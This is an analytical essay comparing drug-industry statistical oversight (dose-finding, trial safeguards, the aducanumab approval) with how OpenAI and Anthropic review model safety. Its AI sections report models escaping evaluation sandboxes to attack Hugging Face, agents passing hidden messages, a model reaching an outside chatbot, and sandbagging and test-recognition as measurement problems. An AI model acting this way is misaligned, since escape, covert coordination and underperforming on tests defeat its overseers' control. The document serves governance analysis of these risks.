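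MCP-Mod, a method for choosing a dose, had clearer support from regulators. The name combines "multiple comparisons" and "modelling", and the method is meant for Phase 2 trials in which nobody knows how a drug's benefit changes with the dose. Before the trial, statisticians list several plausible curves for that relationship. Afterwards, they test each curve against the data, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. If at least one curve passes, they have evidence that the benefit depends on the dose. They then use the best-fitting curve, or an average of several, to estimate which dose gives the benefit they want.

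Suppose four groups of equal size receive 0, 10, 20 or 30 mg, and improve by an average of 2, 5, 6 and 6 points. The statisticians have listed two possible shapes for the response, a straight line and a curve that reaches its full height at 10 mg. To test each shape, they multiply the four results by weights that match it, add the products, and divide by the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

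| Candidate shape | Weights | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 13 | 13 ÷ √20 ≈ 2.9 |
| Early plateau | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 11 ÷ √12 ≈ 3.2 |

If each group's average has a standard error of 1 point, both scores pass the threshold of a little above 2, but the plateau fits better. A straight line fitted to these results would suggest that it takes about 23 mg to get 3 points more than placebo, while the observed results suggest that 10 mg is enough. A team that had assumed a straight line from the start might have taken more than twice the necessary dose into Phase 3, perhaps with more side effects.

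Frank Bretz, José Pinheiro and Michael Branson published MCP-Mod in 2005, and a paper describing free software for it followed in 2009. The EMA issued a formal opinion in 2014 that qualified the method for Phase 2 dose-finding studies, and the FDA designated it "fit for purpose" in 2016. At the 2024 meeting, Akacha and colleagues still listed MCP-Mod among the useful inventions whose uptake varied greatly between companies. No company had to wonder any longer whether regulators would accept the method, but companies still needed people who knew it and wanted to use it.

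### How long adoption takes

These histories are much longer than the three- to five-year plans that David Wright of AstraZeneca described on the podcast The Effective Statistician. The table also includes two other histories that Rufibach discussed on the same podcast.

| Method | Starting point | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Better estimates of side-effect risk | Methods about 50 years old | Old formula still the most common in 2024 |
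| Using adult data in trials with children | Methods available for 20 years or more before systematic use | Systematic use has begun |
| MCP-Mod | Published in 2005 | EMA opinion in 2014, FDA designation in 2016, uneven uptake in 2024 |
| Filling gaps from the placebo group | Published in 2013 | rbmi paper in 2022; Roche's change of analysis public by 2025 |
| Estimands | Rufibach first heard of them around 2015 | First Roche courses around 2018, international guideline in 2019 |

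Wright's figure probably describes how long one company needs to adopt a method once it exists, while the table mostly covers the time from invention to wide use. Statisticians also remember the slow cases because those cases frustrate them, so the list may exaggerate the typical delay.

It can be hard to tell when a method has been fully adopted. By the time of Rufibach's podcast conversation, colleagues from other departments at Roche were asking for training in estimands, but he thought full acceptance across drug development might take another ten years. Akacha still met people who were tired of the subject and felt they were doing exactly what they had done before. When Akacha and colleagues asked heads of statistics which methods companies underused, two of the answers were estimands, described as underused or misused. Counting the trial plans that contain the word "estimand" would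 therefore overstate how much has changed.

Some companies now set more concrete targets. In EFSPI's 2025 survey, one respondent's department had an objective to use covariate adjustment in the primary analysis of suitable trials, and another planned to include estimands in all new trials that year. A third was updating its templates. Others planned only to give presentations or pass on information, which addresses the lack of knowledge but none of the other hurdles.

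### Is the work worth the money?

A methods group may not need many successes to pay for itself. A hypothetical group of ten people costing $4 million a year would cover its costs by preventing one wasted $40 million trial every ten years. That sounds achievable in a company that runs dozens of trials, but much less so in one that runs two. This is only the amount a group would have to save, and there is little evidence of how much these groups have actually saved.

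Devenport and colleagues give no monetary figure for the successes they list, which include plans for stopping trials that are unlikely to succeed. They also cite work by GSK statisticians on formal prior elicitation, in which experts state before a trial how likely they think different results are. The company can use these judgements to calculate a probability of success and decide whether to go ahead.

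GSK could at least test its method without putting a price on it. If experts give each of 20 trials a 60% chance of success, about 12 should succeed. If only six do, the forecasts are too optimistic. The company could also check whether its structured forecasts did better than the informal estimates it would otherwise have used. Even good forecasts would save money only if they changed decisions.

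In 2013, Pfizer scientists reported that model-based drug development had cut the company's annual clinical trial budget by $100 million. This approach uses mathematical models of how a drug behaves in the body and how patients respond to it. The figure is substantial, but it is the company's own estimate, and a budget can fall for many other reasons. Pharmacologists and specialist modellers also do most of this work, so a statistical methods group could claim only part of the credit.

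Savings are easy to overstate. When a company abandons a trial on a methodologist's advice, it saves the rest of the trial's budget. But if the drug would have worked, the company loses future sales and patients lose a treatment. Nobody sees this loss because the trial never finishes. A fair estimate of the savings would have to include how often such advice is wrong.

Another problem is that much of the case for these groups comes from people who lead them or have worked in them, and who naturally write about projects that went well. Walley and Brayshaw (2022) acknowledge this in the subtitle of *From innovative thinking to pharmaceutical industry implementation*, which is "Some success stories". The successes can still be real. Wolbers and colleagues, for example, showed in detail that their method gave more accurate margins of error in simulations. But a collection of successes can't show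 how often methodologists spend years on something that nobody uses. One respondent to the EFSPI survey suggested that companies also share anonymous accounts of failures, which would help.

Industry-wide success rates don't settle the question either. Devenport and colleagues note that approval rates have stayed flat while costs have risen, and argue that companies need better methods. A sceptic could use the same figures to argue that methods groups have become more common without approvals increasing. Neither argument works on its own, because companies have also changed which diseases they study and which drugs they buy. Without the groups, approval rates might have been lower or the same.

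A convincing test would compare similar projects with and without the help of a methods group. A company could introduce a new service in stages, choose at random which project teams get it first, and compare them with the teams still waiting. It would have to decide in advance which outcomes to measure, and the people assessing those outcomes should not know which teams had received help.

Trial success would be a poor main outcome because so much else affects it. Suppose the service raised the success rate of Phase 3 trials from 60% to 65%, which would be extremely valuable. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,470 trials in each group, far more than any company could run. An outcome closer to the methodologists' work, such as whether a trial plan contains a serious statistical flaw, would need fewer. If 30% of plans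 normally had such a flaw and the service halved that share, about 120 plans per group would be enough. Several companies could reach that number together, much as they did for SAVVY.

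## Where does the authority of statisticians in drug companies come from?

A drug company can choose whether to fund a methods group, but it has much less choice about employing statisticians. Regulators expect qualified statisticians to plan and analyse its trials, and they can refuse to approve a drug if the evidence is poor. This arrangement is fairly recent; until 1962, American companies did not have to show that most new drugs worked.

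### How controlled trials became compulsory

A 1938 law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not respond within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* quotes William Goodrich, a former chief lawyer at the agency, on what this evidence was like. A company's doctor would hand out samples, and a physician would write back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

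The eight patients might have been fine without the drug. A letter from a satisfied doctor cannot separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Under the FDA rule now in force, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the purpose of a trial is to make that separation.

After thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects, the U.S. Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. The law required "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective, which it defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA now had to approve each new drug before it went on sale, and had to refuse any that lacked this evidence. The definition does not mention statistics, and Congress left "adequate" and "well-controlled" for others to define. According to Junod, the industry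 did not realise how much it had conceded by accepting the phrase, although a government lawyer saw at once that it "gives us all kinds of power".

The FDA used that power in 1970, when it published detailed criteria for a well-controlled study. It was trying to remove ineffective older drugs from the market, after expert panels had reviewed about 4,000 formulations from 237 firms. The industry's trade association sued. It had largely accepted the criteria as sound science for new drugs, but it wanted them to be guidelines, with a lower standard for drugs already on sale. It argued that Congress had meant to allow any drug that a substantial number of experts believed in, even if most experts disagreed. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*, Judge Latchum (1970) rejected this argument, citing testimony to Congress that doctors had trusted leeches for centuries based on their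 impressions. The FDA eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and combinations.

Companies took time to catch up with the law. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, said of the trials he saw in those years, "There was almost never a statistical plan."

### From number crunchers to partners

A few drug companies employed statisticians in the 1950s. The industry hired many more after 1962, and separate statistics departments became established in the mid to late 1970s. *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of the Biopharmaceutical Section* (Zink and Wu, 2021) gives membership figures for the American professional group, and *The changing landscape of the pharmaceutical statistician* (Burke, 2021) gives them for PSI, a mainly British society. O'Neill (2013) recalls the growth of the FDA's own drug statistics programme in *Promoting the Science of Regulatory Statistics in Support of Regulatory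 Decisionmaking*.

| Group | Early size | Later size |
|---|---|---|
| American pharmaceutical statisticians' group | 100 in 1966 | About 1,500 in 1979 |
| PSI | 47 in 1977 | Over 1,100 in 2004 |
| Statisticians in the FDA's drug programme | About 10 with PhDs in the early 1970s | About 160 in 2013 |

*Strategic use of statistical thinking in drug development* (Rockhold, 2000) describes how the status of statisticians changed, as seen from inside SmithKline Beecham. People in the industry called the 1962 law the "statisticians' lifetime employment act", because companies needed analyses that the FDA's statisticians would accept. In the early 1980s, new rules required an FDA statistical review of every new product application and made the company's statistician a co-author of trial reports. Even then, colleagues mostly saw statisticians as "number crunchers", who approved a design and a sample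 size without doing much to shape either. Rockhold thought that by 2000 companies regarded statisticians as critical to drug development, and gave international guidelines much of the credit for their "leverage and authority".

Rockhold also blamed statisticians for some of their earlier weakness, because they had often recognised that a project needed statistics but failed to speak up.

Regulation was only one reason for the change. Statisticians can also gain authority by being useful. In *The Training of Clinical Trials Statisticians*, Hammond (1980), a physician, drew on experience of chairing an academic network for research on children's cancer. The network had no full-time statistician when Hammond started, and ten years later it had a statistical centre with five statisticians and 20 other staff. Hammond said that clinical researchers had gone from almost no awareness of statistics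 to regarding it as "mandatory", and that in a well-run group the statistician could determine whether a study should happen at all. The network needed statisticians because it was combining results from 28 medical centres, which had to select, treat and measure patients in the same way, not because it was trying to get a drug approved. A drug company has the additional reason that it can't sell its product without them.

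### What the international guidelines require

In the 1990s, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States began to agree common standards through a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its E6 guideline covers the conduct of trials. ACTA's *ICH Guideline Training Part 1* (2020) quotes an earlier version, under which sponsors should use qualified people, such as biostatisticians, at every stage from designing the trial to writing the final report. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) is the current version. Its main part took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and a second annex will follow in January 2027.

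Statistics got its own guideline, E9, in 1998. Lewis (1999), in *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials (ICH E9)*, called the decision to write it "of major importance to all medical statisticians" who worked on new drugs. The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) assumes that an appropriately qualified and experienced statistician will be responsible for all statistical work on a trial. This statistician should also be one of those who approve the protocol and any later changes to it.

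The FDA published E9 as guidance, so a company may use a different approach if it satisfies the law. But the company then has to persuade the agency that its approach is good enough, which is a strong reason to follow the guideline. "Qualified" is also an imprecise term. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* (Zaki, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) found that requirements for statisticians varied and that Europe had no common understanding of them. One proposed European definition accepted a degree in another subject if it had enough statistical content.

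These responsibilities belong to the project statistician. A methods group benefits indirectly, because a statistician who has to approve the protocol has good reason to ask the group for help with a difficult design.

### What each safeguard prevents

Pre-specification stops a company from picking the most flattering result. Suppose a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that could choose its main outcome afterwards could often present this drug as a success. Under E9, the protocol names the main outcome (usually there is only one) before the trial begins. Statisticians finish the detailed analysis plan before they learn which patients received the drug, and they record both dates. Only analyses in the protocol or its formal amendments count as confirmatory.

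A company can still pre-specify a bad analysis. The estimate of side-effect risk in the first section would have been just as wrong if a statistician had written the analysis into the plan a year earlier.

Blinding means hiding whether each patient receives the drug or a comparison treatment, such as a placebo. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know. Doctors therefore can't give one group better care or more generous scores, and the company can't decide which patients to exclude based on the treatment they received. Blinding can fail if the drug has recognisable side effects. The FDA's text of E9 recommends hiding the relevant test results from investigators in such cases.

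It also lets a company fix some mistakes safely. In one European case, a company planned an ovarian cancer trial assuming that the comparison drug would hold back the disease for a certain time. Another study then found that the time was about 50% longer than assumed. The company had not seen the results for each group, so regulators were content for it to wait for 375 cases of progression or death instead of 254. They warned only that the final estimate might be slightly biased.

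During a trial, a data monitoring committee sees each group's results but the company does not, so the company can't look repeatedly and end the trial at a lucky moment. If a company tested a useless drug at five evenly spaced points and stopped as soon as the result passed the usual 5% threshold, its chance of a false success would be about 14%. Statisticians can correct for planned looks by setting stricter thresholds, but only if they know how often someone looked. Trial staff learn only whether the trial will continue, stop or change, which keeps them from recruiting different patients because of how the drug is doing.

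Even a small leak of interim results can matter to regulators. Another company wanted its committee to drop one of three doses partway through two trials in diabetic kidney disease. The committee would do this through an automated telephone system so that the company would not find out which dose was dropped. The company also wanted the committee to recommend a dose for a separate trial, but European regulators objected that this recommendation would reveal something about the interim results.

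The committee's independence has limits. Under E9, a sponsor may set up the committee and have representatives on it, provided written procedures define their role. The sponsor also normally makes the final decision about stopping the trial.

Finally, the regulator's statisticians review the company's evidence, so the company is not its only judge. They can rerun the submitted analysis, compare it with the original plan and try other assumptions. O'Neill recalls that in the 1970s FDA statisticians spent much of their time on badly designed or badly analysed studies, and used the experience to write guidance. At first, FDA statisticians could not take an active part in outside professional groups. *The History of the Biopharmaceutical Section of the American Statistical Association* dates the change in this policy to the early 1970s, after which they could discuss methods with company statisticians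 at meetings.

### How regulators judge methods

Regulators also assess statistical methods before a company has any results, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) did with the dose-finding method MCP-Mod. The EMA's Methodology Working Party brings together experts in biostatistics, modelling and related fields, who write guidelines, train assessors and help with particular products. The agency's Biostatistics Operational Expert Group answers statistical questions from a separate working party that advises companies on planned trials.

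A survey of this advice shows how often regulators object. In *Adaptive clinical trial designs for European marketing authorization*, Elsäßer, Regnstrom and colleagues (2014) searched the agency's letters to companies from January 2007 to May 2012 and found 59 about adaptive designs. These designs let a company change a trial partway through in response to its results, for example by adding patients or dropping a dose.

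| Regulators' response | Proposals | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 15 (25%) | No major problem |
| Accepted conditionally | 32 (54%) | Sound in principle, but the company had to resolve some concerns |
| Not accepted | 12 (20%) | Regulators recommended a different approach |

The regulators were therefore open to new methods, but they found a major problem in three-quarters of the proposals. In 19 of the 59 letters, they expressed concern about the risk of false positives. Of the 41 letters from 2009 onwards, 12 included questions about whether the company had justified its design, and 12 included warnings of possible bias.

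The kidney trials contained an error that Elsäßer and colleagues call common. The company planned to start with three doses, drop one and test the remaining two, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, for a total of 5%. But it would choose which dose to drop partly from interim results. If it could always drop the dose that was going to look worst at the end, it would in effect have three chances of success, and the total could approach 7.5%. Choosing at an interim point gives the company only part of this advantage, but the regulators still refused to endorse the test and suggested valid alternatives.

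Elsäßer and colleagues were surprised that companies still had trouble controlling false positives, since statisticians had already developed many ways to do it. In the survey, outside statisticians found serious problems in plans that companies had put before a regulator. The survey can't show whether methods groups prevent these errors, because it doesn't record which companies had such groups, and a quarter of the requests came from small or medium-sized firms.

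Several people who wrote the survey worked for regulators, and the EMA approved the manuscript. Companies choose whether to ask for this advice, and neither side has to follow it. Elsäßer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which companies that followed the advice were more likely to win approval. That may be because the advice was good, or because companies that follow advice tend to have better drugs.

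The power to reject a method can also discourage good ones. Ivan Chan of Bristol Myers Squibb told Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Industry Statisticians Discuss Influence on Regulatory Guidance, Policies*, that companies usually choose the most conservative approach that every agency will accept. A company's regulatory department may block a new method before any regulator sees it. But company statisticians can help change the rules. Chan belonged to an industry group that began promoting adaptive designs in 2005, and the FDA published draft guidance on them in 2010 and a final version in 2019.

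### Influence without a veto

Methodologists say their groups advise on analyses but normally cannot veto them, although nobody seems to have surveyed how many groups can. Companies take this advice seriously largely because a regulator may later reject a poor analysis.

Suppose a methods group warns that a planned analysis has a one-in-five chance of rejection, which would force the company to run another $100 million trial. The expected cost is $20 million, so even a manager with no interest in statistics should spend $5 million to fix the problem. Without an outside check, the manager would have to care about the right answer for its own sake to spend that money.

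This would explain why methodologists have more influence over the main analysis of a Phase 3 trial, which regulators examine closely, than over routine side-effect tables, where the old formula has survived because the guidelines don't rule it out. Persuasion still matters, since Roche's statisticians convinced the company to adopt an analysis that made its drug look less effective. But an AI developer that copied only the internal group would leave out much of what makes companies listen to such groups.

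### Aducanumab and the limits of statistical authority

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what can happen when the regulator's statisticians object. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen ran two Phase 3 trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. In March 2019 it stopped both for futility, meaning a planned interim analysis had predicted they would probably fail.

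The prediction assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials, so it used their combined results to forecast the rest of each trial. This is reasonable for identical trials, but it can mislead when their results differ. If a drug is 4 points ahead of placebo in one trial and level with it in the other, the combined estimate is 2 points, and the first trial looks less promising than it would on its own.

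The results did differ. By the time Biogen stopped the trials, more patients had completed treatment than the interim analysis had included. With their data added, patients on the high dose in EMERGE declined 22% less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2% more than those on placebo. Biogen argued that too few patients in ENGAGE had received the full dose for long enough, and that a few had declined unusually fast. This could be true, but Biogen came up with this explanation after seeing the results, which pre-specification is meant to guard against.

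The FDA's clinical staff found EMERGE persuasive and thought they could explain ENGAGE's result, but its statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, concluded that the two trials together did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked, and that Biogen needed to run another trial. In November 2020, the agency asked a committee of outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

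The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval. This route lets the agency rely on a surrogate, a measure such as a laboratory result that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab had clearly reduced amyloid in both trials, and the FDA required Biogen to run another trial to confirm that this helped patients. The agency had not asked its advisers to consider accelerated approval, and three of them resigned.

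Massie objected that the trials had not shown slower decline, but this no longer settled the matter once the FDA based its decision on amyloid. Statisticians could confirm that amyloid had fallen, but judging whether this would help patients also required knowledge of biology. E9 warns that some treatments with very good results on a surrogate have harmed patients. In 2022, a large trial of lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, found 27% less decline than on placebo. That result supports the FDA's reliance on amyloid, but it does not show that aducanumab works.

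Other institutions were more cautious. The EMA's drug committee recommended against approval in December 2021. In April 2022, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials. Few people received the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. The company said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and had not made the decision because of safety or effectiveness, so the withdrawal does not prove the statisticians right.

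The safeguards made the conflict visible. Biogen had committed to the main outcome in advance and had to submit both trials, so it could not present EMERGE alone. But the FDA's statisticians, like a company's methods group, could only advise the people who made the decision. If a methodologist had warned Biogen in 2020 that the FDA would never approve the drug on this evidence, the later approval would have given managers less reason to heed the next warning, even if the methodologist had been right about the evidence.

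## How do AI developers organise the people who test and align their models?

The FDA's statisticians could not stop the approval of aducanumab, but they did not work for Biogen, the company seeking it. At an AI developer, the people who test a model, the people who review the results and the people who decide on its release are usually colleagues, so it matters who appoints the reviewers and who can ignore them. OpenAI has published detailed rules on both, and events in 2026 put those rules under strain.

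### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Staff first run automated tests of skills that serve as proxies for a dangerous capability, and compare the scores with cutoffs the company set in advance. They then send the group a Capabilities Report with the results and any information that might affect how to interpret them. The group can reach a conclusion from the report or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

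If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

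Setting the marks in advance resembles pre-specification, but the marks alone don't decide the outcome. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Under a rigid rule, METR's inflated first estimate for GPT-5.4 would have had to stand. But the same freedom could help a company dismiss an unwelcome score, much as Biogen found reasons to discount the trial that failed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says the company has sometimes been cautious instead, treating a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out.

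The group's members are leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members to renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, reported in April 2025 that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. OpenAI expects the post to rotate, so someone else may hold it now.

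The chief executive or delegate also makes the release decision, accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf and provides the resources for safeguards. They can decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its advice. Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and can report possible breaches of the framework.

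The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates developers' safety practices, recommends removing the leadership's power to override the group. This would help less than it seems, because the leadership could still choose the members and chair every year. A chief executive who couldn't reject the group's advice would also have a stronger reason to appoint people who rarely object.

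Methods groups in drug companies usually have no veto either, but they can point out that the FDA must approve the drug. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release. If OpenAI's chief executive rejects good advice, a committee of the board is the main body that can still object.

### The board committee and its two requests for delay

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that preserved the committee's power over safety. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop it from releasing a model.

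Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, collected what is publicly known about how the committee uses this power. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its questions or requests for more data had also delayed a model "many other times", and that there had been no pushback.

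This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't say which models were delayed, why, or for how long. The committee may have found a flaw in an evaluation or may have wanted more time to read. The informal requests for data could be as important as the two formal ones, since asking for better evidence is closer to what a methodologist does.

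The committee's members are all part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. OpenAI may provide help without announcing it. If it provides none, the committee has to rely on the company's own analyses, which part-time directors, unlike the FDA's statisticians, can't easily rerun.

Kolter is also the only director who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The agreements require a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026.

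### One set of rules for the law and another for the company

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework partly shows who is responsible for safety at the company, because it lists who may propose changes to the document: the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

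The two frameworks differ in force. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the newer, legal framework, but that framework refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about releases. Not For Private Gain calls the legal framework "watered-down". For example, it does not require OpenAI to stop developing a model with "Critical" abilities, nor does it make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it will keep using both frameworks, and that the voluntary one sometimes goes further than the law.

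In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under its voluntary 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some of its work in August but restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and had still not updated the framework.

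OpenAI listed four safeguards for Astra: isolated test environments, restricted network access, extra monitoring and stronger protection against theft of the model. These may have been the right measures, but the company chose them while it was already deciding what to do with the model. Pre-specification would have required it to choose them earlier.

### Decisions before release

Much of the Preparedness Framework concerns the release of models, but OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 involved models it was still testing. In July, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

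Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, describes several earlier chances to stop. In May, a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations three days later. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' recorded reasoning, but was not running them on these evaluations.

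People close to the work made these decisions, apparently without an advisory group or a formal report, and none of the decisions was about releasing a model. It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes. An organisation chart that starts with the release decision leaves out whoever can stop an evaluation at a weekend, a role whose closest counterpart in a drug trial is the data monitoring committee.

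The safety-case guidelines that OpenAI published in September would put formal checks on training itself. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, summarised the procedure:

1. The training team prepares a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
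3. Senior reviewers, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the documents. Each of them can veto the run.

The guidelines also hold the senior managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Safety and Security Committee should have access to the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check that the arguments are valid. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

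The head of safety would therefore have a veto over training, a power the Safety Advisory Group lacks over release. But the value of several vetoes depends on whether the reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If all three rely on the same misleading evaluation, they will tend to miss the flaw together, and three vetoes may be little better than one. Extra vetoes also block more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly blocks one in ten, three independent reviewers will together block about 27%.

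The dissenting report is the guidelines' best protection against a shared mistake because its author has to look for one. But the author examines one safety case at a time, presumably while a training team waits. Someone who studies the same kind of evaluation across many models is more likely to find an error that looks normal in each case, as the side-effect estimates did. That person could also give each new dissenter a list of problems to look for.

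### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI published a document describing its later reviews in November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before employees use it in their ordinary work, and another before it is released to the public. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

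OpenAI isolates models during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Letting staff use a model is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages, source code and the company's own infrastructure. Before taking that step, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how the new model tends to behave. Replayed sessions should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, and such recognition was the problem with GPT-5.5's results in the first section.

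Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers. Staff review alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. Internal use therefore supplies some of the evidence for release, although this evidence comes from employees' ordinary work rather than a designed study.

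On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now use a central control to stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay in September came after the investigation began, so the new control will help most if the person investigating has the authority to use it.

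Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The same group therefore advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough and settles disputes about whether to publicise their failures.

### Who designs OpenAI's evaluations?

OpenAI's published rules are much clearer about who reviews an evaluation than about who designs it. The Preparedness Framework states only that "our team" develops or adopts the tests. In April 2025, just after the company reorganised its safety staff, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work, with different teams focusing on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The Head of Preparedness listed in the 2026 framework may have brought some of this work together again, but the framework does not describe the job.

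OpenAI also promises to advance "the science of capability measurement" for risks it does not yet know how to measure well. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. In the 2026 framework, OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control, and its approach to harmful manipulation, as exploratory. Working out how to measure these risks is a job for evaluation methodologists, but neither framework names a team responsible for it. OpenAI may well have such a team and see no need to mention it in a policy document.

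NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) identifies Lama Ahmad, who has spoken publicly about OpenAI's programme for embedded assessors, as the company's "frontier assurances lead". The job title suggests someone who arranges for others to check the company's claims rather than someone who develops the methods they use.

A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were "very siloed". The employee could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. This is only one person's account, but if it was typical, a better evaluation developed by one team might have taken a long time to reach the others.

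### Anthropic's officer and its internal critics

Anthropic assigned one team to criticise another's safety evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. According to the system card, the Frontier Red Team tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a capability report on its findings. A second team, Alignment Stress-Testing, gave its own feedback on the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided how strong the model's safeguards had to be.

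The officer's main duty was to make sure the company carried out its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024. Before going ahead with a release, the policy required Kaplan and the chief executive to share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects directors.

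A senior scientist such as Kaplan can understand the evidence and has enough standing to hold up a release, but his two jobs meant that he judged the risk of models he had a leading part in building. OpenAI's guidelines raise the same difficulty by giving vetoes to the chief scientist and a research manager. A similar arrangement in a drug company would have the head of research approve the safety analysis, with no regulator to read it afterwards.

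Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team comes closer to a methods group than anything in OpenAI's frameworks. The company set it up to look for ways its alignment methods and evaluations could fail, so the team studied the methods rather than a single model. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with reviews by this team and METR. Readers could compare the company's argument with its own staff's objections, which drug companies seldom allow. But a full methods group would also have to build better evaluations and help people use them.

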